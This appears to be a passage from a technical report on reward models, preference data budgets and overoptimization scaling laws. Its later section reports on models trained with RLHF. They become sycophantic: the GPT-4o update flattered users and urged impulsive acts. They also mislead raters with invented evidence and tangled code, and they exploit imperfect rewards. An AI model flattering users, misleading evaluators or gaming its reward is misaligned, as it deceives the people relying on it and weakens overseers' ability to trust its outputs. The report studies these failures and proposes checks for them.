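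Judges that write out their reasoning have the same problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL twice, once with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B as judge and once with RRM-32B, a model specially trained to judge. The two judges were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's performance kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

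Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. RL against such a judge trains the model to use bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

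Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the language model trained with each judge, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly argued correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations rest on a handful of trained models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. But a comparison using Qwen3-8B as the judge is hard to dismiss. Training it to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the language model trained with it scored 57.6 on average, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the untrained judge. When the judge was also rewarded for sound reasons, the language model scored 59.7.

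Better reward models sometimes produce better language models. Wang and colleagues report gains of 4% to 8% on their company's internal tests after adding forum training to the reward model. But a developer can't tell from a leaderboard whether a particular reward model will help. A cheap first check is to have the reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the language model it will train, on each of 200 prompts, and have people compare each pick with a random answer. At 36 cents a comparison, this costs $72. It would catch a poor match between the reward model and the language model, but not a collapse that appears only after many steps of RL.

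### The alternatives

A developer with a set of judgements, or a way to get them, has four main options.

| Method | Paid once | Paid for 1.6 million new answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Nothing, because it needs no new answers |
| Scalar reward model | Preference pairs and a short training run | About $24 |
| Judge that reasons at length | A prompt, and perhaps training as a judge | About $2,000 |
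| Judge with a written rubric | A rubric for each kind of prompt, or for each prompt | $500 or more |

The third row assumes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict at the price of Banerjee and colleagues' judge. For the last three methods, the developer also pays to generate the answers and run the RL.

DPO is the simplest choice for a fixed set of preference pairs, and it performs nearly as well as PPO with a reward model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the starting model's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. The best PPO run scored slightly higher, but it was selected from runs with 17 reward models and various settings, so a developer with one attempt might not match it. Asghari and colleagues found that a reward model has a clearer advantage when developers collect labels during training.

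A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, outputs only a number. It is fast, and with enough carefully prepared data it can match much larger language models as a judge. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used as judges. In their JudgeBench results, how well scalar models compare with models that reason depends on the subject.

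| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |

Reasoning helps a judge more when it can work out the right answer, as in coding, than when it has to recall a fact. This evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models, and current judges are stronger. Reasoning also made most of the judges that Lai and colleagues tested more likely to be right for sound reasons. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 24.9% to 29.5% when it reasoned first.

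A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must do. For the headache question, it might require the reply to ask about fever and a stiff neck, say when to get care promptly, and avoid promising that the headache will pass. The judge checks the reply against each item. A developer who finds a mistake in the rubric can edit a sentence instead of collecting new labels, and anyone can read the rubric to see what the model is rewarded for.

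Rubrics may also reduce the data a judge needs. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. The rubric writer scored 85.6 after 1,000 training examples and 86.0 after 12,000. The judge stopped improving after about 3,000 of the 20,000 available examples. These scores measure judging, and the experiments with PPO and *R-Align* suggest that a model trained on the verdicts may not do equally well. On RewardBench 2, LMUnit, a rubric-based judge with 72 billion parameters, averaged 82.1, while the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 84.1. LMUnit was better at spotting factual errors but worse at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

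### Why too much training makes answers worse

Every option in the table gives the language model an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" as the best of ten answers, but a muddled sentence about a tornado as the best of 100. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

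Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a model from its starting copy. It is the average of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the trained model's answers. The penalty in the RL objective uses the same log-ratio. KL is zero when the two models are identical. The overoptimization laws use its square root, d = √KL.

There is a simple reason for the square root. Suppose that the true rewards of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole curve up by m takes a KL of m²/(2σ²), and solving for m gives

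m = σ · √2 · d

At best, the gain grows in proportion to d, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL. Aouad and colleagues proved that no method can do better under the bell-curve assumption.

An imperfect reward model falls short of that line in two ways. First, part of its score is noise, so some of the optimization favors answers that were scored too high by chance. Noise alone would slow progress but not reverse it. The reversal probably comes from the second problem, which is that RL can produce answers unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that replies about headaches tend to be preferred when they list more warning signs. This is true for replies that list three or four, but RL can then produce replies that list forty.

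Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each way of using the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the true reward, measured from the starting model's average, is

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

and for RL it is

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage from pushing further. (This β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty strength β in the RL objective or DPO.) At the peak, the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

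peak at d = α / (2β), with reward α² / (4β)

For RL, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with reward β · exp(α/β − 1)

The true reward falls back to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak for best-of-n, and at e (about 2.7) times that distance for RL.

### A worked example

For best-of-n, the KL follows directly from the number of answers: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. (These values, and the ones for RL below, are invented.)

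| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward peaks at 148 answers, but 16 answers give 90% of that reward with about a ninth of the compute. A developer using best-of-n will usually stop adding answers before overoptimization becomes serious.

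Suppose a better reward model lowers β to 0.20. The peak moves to d = 2.5 and the reward there rises to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 answers. At 16 answers, the reward rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. A better reward model therefore helps most when a developer intends to optimize heavily against it.

RL pushes much harder, and its peak is more sensitive to β. With α at 1:

| β | Peak d | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak |
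|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

If a developer used the weaker reward model but trained to a KL of 20.1, the true reward would fall from its peak to 1.12, even if the measured reward was still rising. A model that has learned to exploit its reward sometimes also starts to misbehave in other ways, which the section on reliability covers.

In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, α stayed almost the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as they grew. More labels also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but in a less regular pattern. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL for a six-billion-parameter language model as for one with 1.2 billion, so a larger language model did not seem to need a better reward model. The KL penalty in the RL objective kept the model closer to its starting point, as stopping early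 would, but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

RL reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

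Skipping the reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged, also rises and then falls in DPO and related methods. The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well as the RL formula, so the exact formula matters less than the shape. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

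The collapse with RRM-32B shows that reasoning judges are vulnerable too. Malik and colleagues found that many reward models do equally well in PPO, but they reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline. Their results also show that a reward model's quality depends on the language model it trains, so a developer can't reuse α and β from one pairing in another.

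The main addition in 2026 is a clearer account of what labels buy. Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad and colleagues derived one from the bell-curve model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra training is wasted or harmful when there are too few comparisons, and more comparisons don't help if there is too little training. The allowed KL should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by ln 10, or about 2.3. In best-of-n selection, that corresponds to choosing from roughly ten times as many answers.

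Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of labels with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal RL, but they did not train a language model. Like Gao and colleagues, they took their labels from a reward model. Human labels add a further gap, because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks better, which is not a loss under either law.

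## Dividing a budget between example answers and judgements

After choosing a source of labels, a developer has to decide how to divide the budget between demonstrations, which SFT uses, and preference pairs. Experiments consistently support starting with a few demonstrations and spending most of a large budget on preference pairs. The exact split usually matters less than one might expect.

### Demonstrations first, then preference pairs

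Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared ways of dividing a data budget between demonstrations and preference pairs for DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs, using Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters and four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Each budget was a number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, of which all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations.

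With fewer than about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, and the best share of preference pairs grew with the budget. On three of the four tasks, a well-split set of 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs) matched a set of 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs).

Skipping supervised fine-tuning worked badly, especially in mathematics. In one test problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

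| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Answer to the boots problem |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered steps that repeat the same line, with no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference pairs | Clear steps and the right answer |

The likely cause is DPO's frozen reference copy of the model. A base model often answers such problems in a few words, so learning to reason in steps moves it far from the copy, which DPO discourages. A little SFT first trains the model to reason in steps, and the reference copy is then made from that trained model. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT improved results on mathematics tests by 15% to 20%. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the copy, helped only slightly.

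### Share of examples and share of money

Most of these comparisons count examples, as if a demonstration and a preference label cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce their mathematics data, at about 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per preference label. They recalculated the results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Beyond small budgets, putting more money into SFT helped only when a demonstration cost much less than a preference label.

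For human data, they assumed that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference label. That is probably too low, because their price for demonstrations comes from datasets of short text pairs, not full answers. If demonstrations make up a share s of the examples and each costs ρ times as much as a preference pair, their share of the money is

s · ρ / (s · ρ + 1 − s)

The table shows this share when one example in ten is a demonstration.

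| Price of a demonstration relative to a pair (ρ) | Share of money spent on demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 94 (a US attorney's time at $375 and $4) | 91% |

At lawyers' rates, even a small set of demonstrations uses up nearly the whole budget, so it makes more sense to have a language model draft the answers and pay the experts to correct or compare them. Model-written demonstrations cost 0.23 cents each, or $23 for 10,000, so a developer can generate as many as SFT can use and spend the rest of the budget on judgements.

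### How exact the split has to be

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose estimates of training costs appeared earlier, asked how far a developer can stray from the best split without losing much. For a model of size N, a budget B and a share r spent on SFT, let P(N, r, B) be the score after training. With a tolerance ε, the near-optimal region is the set of all r for which

P(N, r, B) ≥ (1 − ε) · (best score over all splits)

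Suppose that five splits give these invented scores:

| Share spent on SFT | Score | Within 5% of the best | Within 10% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | No | No |
| 25% | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | 57 | No | Yes |
| 100% | 54 | No | No |

The region covers a quarter of the possible range at the stricter tolerance (25% to 50%) and half at the looser one (25% to 75%). The real experiments used the same four tasks as Raghavendra and colleagues, and on most of them the region covered 55% to 75% of the range at 10% tolerance.

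But a 10% tolerance is generous. In the earlier Tülu 3 experiment, preference training raised the average benchmark score from 57.2 to 63.4. Ten per cent below 63.4 is 57.1, so a model with no preference training would have counted as near-optimal. The near-optimal region can also look wide because training hardly helps. On helpfulness, for instance, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and at most about 2.3 afterwards. A tolerance of 5% or less is better suited to a developer who cares about gains of a few points.

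The range of near-optimal splits usually widened as models grew. Part of the widening is arithmetic, because larger models tend to score higher and 10% of a higher score is a larger drop in points. When Wang and colleagues instead allowed every model the same drop in points, the widening mostly remained for Qwen but weakened for Llama. The eight-billion-parameter Llama had only one near-optimal split on mathematics under this fixed allowance.

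A small model can be used to choose a good split for a larger one. The method trains the smallest model in a family on five splits, finds the range of near-optimal splits, and uses the midpoint of that range for the larger model. In tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, this choice scored within 5% of the larger model's best in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%. An even split was less reliable. For Llama on helpfulness, it scored within 5% of the best only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for splits taken from the small model.

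Five trials on a one-billion-parameter model cost about $2 in computing, a fifth of what they cost on an eight-billion-parameter model. However, using the smaller model doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The trials use the full target budget, so testing every split of 10,000 examples requires 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, twice as many examples as the developer meant to buy. Buying that many human labels would defeat the purpose of the trials. A developer could run them on synthetic or public data instead, but would then have to assume that the best split is the same for human data.

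The results also cover a limited range of conditions. The main analysis covers budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, because smaller ones gave noisy results. The researchers tested only five splits of the budget in most experiments, although a check with nine gave similar regions. They trained with LoRA, usually once per setting, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Each model learned one task from data much like the test data, whereas an assistant has to learn many tasks at once.

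The size of the near-optimal region also depends on prices. As demonstrations became up to ten times as expensive as preference pairs, the region generally widened, so the division of money mattered less. When preference pairs cost twice as much as demonstrations, the region shrank. For a one-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, only one of the tested splits was then near-optimal, even at 10% tolerance. For the eight-billion-parameter version, the region covered a quarter of the range of splits.

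### What published recipes chose

Early alignment methods relied heavily on people. In 2023, Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, which would cost about $500,000 at 36 cents each. A year later, NVIDIA aligned Nemotron-4 mostly with synthetic data. The table compares InstructGPT, from 2022, with two versions of Olmo 3, from late 2025.

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | RL prompts |
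|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 13,000 | 33,000 prompts with human rankings | 31,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 pairs | 171,950 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2,253,916 | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 |

Demonstrations made up 28% of InstructGPT's data and 89% of Olmo 3 Instruct's, excluding RL data and counting each InstructGPT ranking once. Language models wrote most of Olmo's demonstrations, so each one cost very little, and the set had to cover everything from chat to tool use. That may be why Olmo's share looks like the opposite of what Raghavendra and colleagues recommend.

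Extra preference pairs also stopped helping on some tests. *Olmo 3* reports that scores on a chat test and on logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising beyond that. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs rather than maximising it.

Olmo 3 Instruct's preference labels involved no human judges. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data included 125,000 pairs in which a larger model's answer was automatically preferred to a smaller model's, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. In a development version, the automatic pairs alone raised the average over nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 57.6, the judged pairs alone raised it to 57.4, and both together raised it to 60.4.

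NVIDIA's recent open recipes still use human preferences to train the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers, roughly half of them from the human-labelled sets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For other pairs, a weaker model wrote the good answer and a stronger model wrote the bad one, for instance after being given a slightly different question. Otherwise the reward model could have simply learned to recognise the stronger model's writing.

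*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its judge on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a public collection of about 140,000 human votes on chatbot answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture.

Much of the remaining training data consists of tasks that a program can check. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,244 tasks in the RL data NVIDIA released for Nemotron 3 Nano, including mathematics, programming and producing data in a required format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes another kind of training signal that NVIDIA added for its largest model. After SFT and RL, the model wrote its own answers, and more than ten specialist models guided it token by token. This stage requires a great deal of computing but no new human labels.

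Outsiders generally can't tell how many of the labels used for closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini came from people, how the developers divided them between SFT and preference training, or how much data the developers bought and discarded. Raghavendra and colleagues note that leading developers rarely disclose what they pay for human annotation.

### A plan for $20,000

The following illustrative plan is for a developer who wants to make a model of about eight billion parameters more helpful. No experiment has tested it as a whole. It uses Banerjee and colleagues' prices of about one cent per synthetic pair and $1.30 per human label.

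| Purchase | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic preference pairs | About 49,000 | $500 |
| Human labels on selected pairs | 4,000 | $5,200 |
| Human labels kept for testing | 2,000 | $2,600 |
| Held back until the first results | | $11,700 |

The first $500 should buy most of the benefit of synthetic data, since the gains in the equal-budget experiment levelled off after a few hundred dollars. Developers don't need to buy demonstrations separately, because the preferred answer in each pair can serve as one, as it did for Banerjee and colleagues. However, Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early tests when they used the same prompts for both SFT and DPO. A cautious developer could use a quarter of the pairs for SFT and the rest for DPO, then compare the result with using every pair for both. At the training costs Wang and colleagues measured, one DPO pass over all 49,000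 pairs costs about $15. Trying five splits on a small model needs no extra labels.

The 4,000 human labels cover about 8% of the synthetic pairs and should replace the AI judge's labels where those are probably wrong. Buying human labels for unrelated prompts and pooling all the data would repeat the mixture that failed in the equal-budget experiment. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that small amounts of targeted human data might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve, but they haven't tested this, so it is worth training one model with the corrections and one without.

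The 2,000 test labels must stay out of training (the next section covers test design). If the developer uses 400 of them to compare the two models, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A win rate of 58% for the corrected model would justify buying more corrections, while 52% would not.

The reserve is more than half the budget because the first results can change what is worth buying. At $1.30 each, $11,700 buys 9,000 more labels, bringing the total to 13,000 human training labels. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data below 10,000 pairs for two of the three models, so the developer can still switch to mostly human data if the synthetic results are disappointing. On summaries, even 12,000 human pairs did not match synthetic data, so a stronger judge or better-written answers would be a more sensible purchase. The reserve also has to cover failed runs and the work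 of writing guidelines, which the prices don't include.

If a human label costs 36 cents instead, the same 6,000 labels cost $2,160 and the reserve grows to $17,340, but the order of purchases stays the same.

### If the labels need doctors

The same plan would be far too expensive for medical questions like the headache example. Suppose a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two answers. Each label would cost $7.50, and the 6,000 human labels would cost $45,000.

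| Purchase | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic preference pairs | About 49,000 | $500 |
| Doctors' labels on selected pairs | 800 | $6,000 |
| Doctors' labels kept for testing | 400 | $3,000 |
| Held back until the first results | | $10,500 |

The developer's 400 test labels are enough for only one comparison with a five-point margin of error. Doctors should therefore judge only the pairs where the choice depends on medical content, and crowdworkers can judge the rest.

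Part of the reserve could pay doctors to write a rubric. Twenty hours of their time would cost $3,000, the same as 400 labels, and an LLM judge could apply the rubric to all 49,000 pairs. Demonstrations would be a worse use of the money, since each takes half an hour and costs $75.

### If a program can check the answers

When answers are checkable, as in mathematics or programming, most of the money can move from labels to computing.

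| Purchase | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic preference pairs | About 49,000 | $500 |
| Human labels kept for testing | 500 | $650 |
| Computing for RL, including a reserve | 9,425 processor-hours at an illustrative $2 | $18,850 |

The preference pairs stay in the plan because the Olmo developers found that RL improved their model more after DPO than straight after SFT. Their checkers replace the human labels. One compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, another runs code against test cases, and a third checks instructions such as a word limit. To avoid wasting compute on easy problems, they had their seven-billion-parameter model attempt each problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than five times.

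RL on long answers is expensive. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the developers used 28 groups of H100 processors. With eight processors in each group, $18,850 would pay for about 42 hours of training on this hardware, so a smaller model or shorter answers would suit this budget better.

More compute can keep helping without new prompts. When the Olmo developers extended the model's RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but its win rate on the AlpacaEval chat test fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The 500 human test labels are meant to detect that kind of loss, which a mathematics checker would miss.

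## How each data source makes models unreliable and how to check

Human labels can teach a model to please people instead of informing them, and training on another model's text can pass on that model's unintended behaviors. These faults often don't affect benchmark scores, so developers have to test for each one separately.

### Raters who reward agreement

On April 25, 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new reward signal in the update's RL stage, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been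 holding sycophancy in check.

Shifting a modest amount of weight from the main signal to thumbs data can make the combined reward favor agreeing with a user over correcting them. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an agreeing reply 0.2 below a correction, while the thumbs data score it 0.5 above. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on the thumbs data, the agreeing reply scores 0.06 lower overall, but with 60% on the main signal, it scores 0.08 higher.

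*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer the reply that agrees over the one that corrects it 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If all agreeing replies get one reward and all corrections get another, ideal RL multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

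| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after RL, from 20% | Agreement after RL, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

A model that rarely agrees with false claims to begin with is fairly safe under light training, but not under heavy training.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and his co-authors generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored the replies with public reward models, and on 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of n replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others. An average over all the questions would partly hide the increase in sycophancy.

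Users seem to like models that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

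In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and pushed back repeatedly on its answers to factual questions. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special prompt and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, although the emails they revised with it were about as good. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the one with no special prompt, so these participants seem to have disliked being corrected more than they enjoyed praise.

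This helps explain why OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small live trial liked the update. But such a trial mostly measures approval, and training on the thumbs data had already taught the model to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

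A direct test for sycophancy is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer, and count how many correct answers become wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that agree with it. Thumbs ratings are collected this way, so it may help to have someone else judge the answers and supply the correct one.

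Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not tested it in training, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model could learn to fool during RL.

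### Raters who approve wrong answers

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because it looks right, and RL can make this more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary PPO to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and the other to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. Every task had a known solution, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

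| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RL | Wrong answers approved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple test cases | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RL, correctness barely changed, but the reading model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that people found convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. They spent slightly longer on each program than before, 558 seconds against 540, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

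When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the weak reward rather than RL itself. The experiment used small models that are now old and covered only two tasks. Naveed and Fain's study supports the same conclusion, but they changed a system prompt and did not train a model.

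A probe of the model's internal activity did little better than chance at detecting flawed code, though it was almost perfect on a deliberately sabotaged model. A more useful warning sign was that approval rose while accuracy on questions with known answers stayed flat. To check for this, a developer can have people judge 100 wrong answers from the model before training and 100 from after, then compare the share they accept as correct. The difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect increases like those in the table. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 per reading judgement, so the check would cost at most $600 at those rates.

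### Disagreement that an average hides

Raters often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, as Pyatkin points out, and this matters even more for the trained model's behavior than for the price of a label. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer a cautious reply to the headache question and 30% prefer a brief one, so the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the model starts out giving the two replies equally often, ideal RL with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of the cautious one by e^8.5, and the model then gives it more than 99.9% of the time. The average rating improves, but the 30% who prefer the brief reply almost never get it.

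AI labels can add to the problem, because a model predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a four-billion-parameter model predict the choices of people described in short profiles, then worked out whose predictions to replace with real labels. The value of replacing one is roughly

expected error of the AI label × weight of the person's group × (u + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

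Here u measures how accurately the current labels represent that person, from 0 to 1, and ρ sets how strongly to favour people whom the labels represent badly. If errors and weights are equal, setting ρ to −5, one of the tested values, makes a label from someone with u = 0.6 count about four times as much as one from someone with u = 0.9.

Replacing 20% of the AI labels in this way recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by using only AI labels. But the people and their preferences were synthetic, so the saving with real users is unknown. Ding and colleagues also proved that maximising average accuracy can leave one group's accuracy far below an acceptable level, even when the budget is large enough to serve every group.

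The simplest check is to report win rates separately for each group. Each group then needs a large enough sample of its own, since 400 comparisons split evenly across eight groups leave only 50 for each.

### Raters who use a chatbot

Paid raters can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, so the developer pays human rates for AI labels. Measuring agreement between raters won't reveal this. Agreement may even rise, since raters who copy the same chatbot will tend to give the same verdict.

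Questions on which people and language models are known to differ can help. In *Judging the Judges*, people preferred the answer with markdown formatting 57% of the time, and the most biased judges preferred it 97% of the time. If a batch of raters chooses markdown 69% of the time, the estimated share of copied verdicts is

(69 − 57) / (97 − 57) = 30%

With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, assuming the developer already knows how often people choose markdown. The 30 pairs in that experiment are too few to establish that rate, so the developer should first collect a baseline from supervised raters. Disabling pasting also helps for written answers, as Naveed and Fain did when participants drafted their emails.

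### Judges that favour related models

When one language model writes the training data and a related model judges the result, the scores can be too high. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

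The leakage score measures this bias by comparing the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the bias is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average bias for the two students in a pair. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B students whose teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, or models that learned from them.

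| Relation between the data's writer and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Not every pair of models showed the effect, which was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when students trained on the teachers' preference labels with DPO instead of on demonstrations, so demonstrations seem to cause more leakage than preference labels.

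The judges could not tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognises the text is not a safeguard. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests they had picked up their teachers' style. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

This type of bias could have affected the equal-budget experiment. The model that wrote Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic text had learned partly from the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the finished models were graded by another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The connection is indirect, so any effect is probably small. This bias can't explain why AI labels did as well as human ones in Lee and colleagues' study, because the raters there were human.

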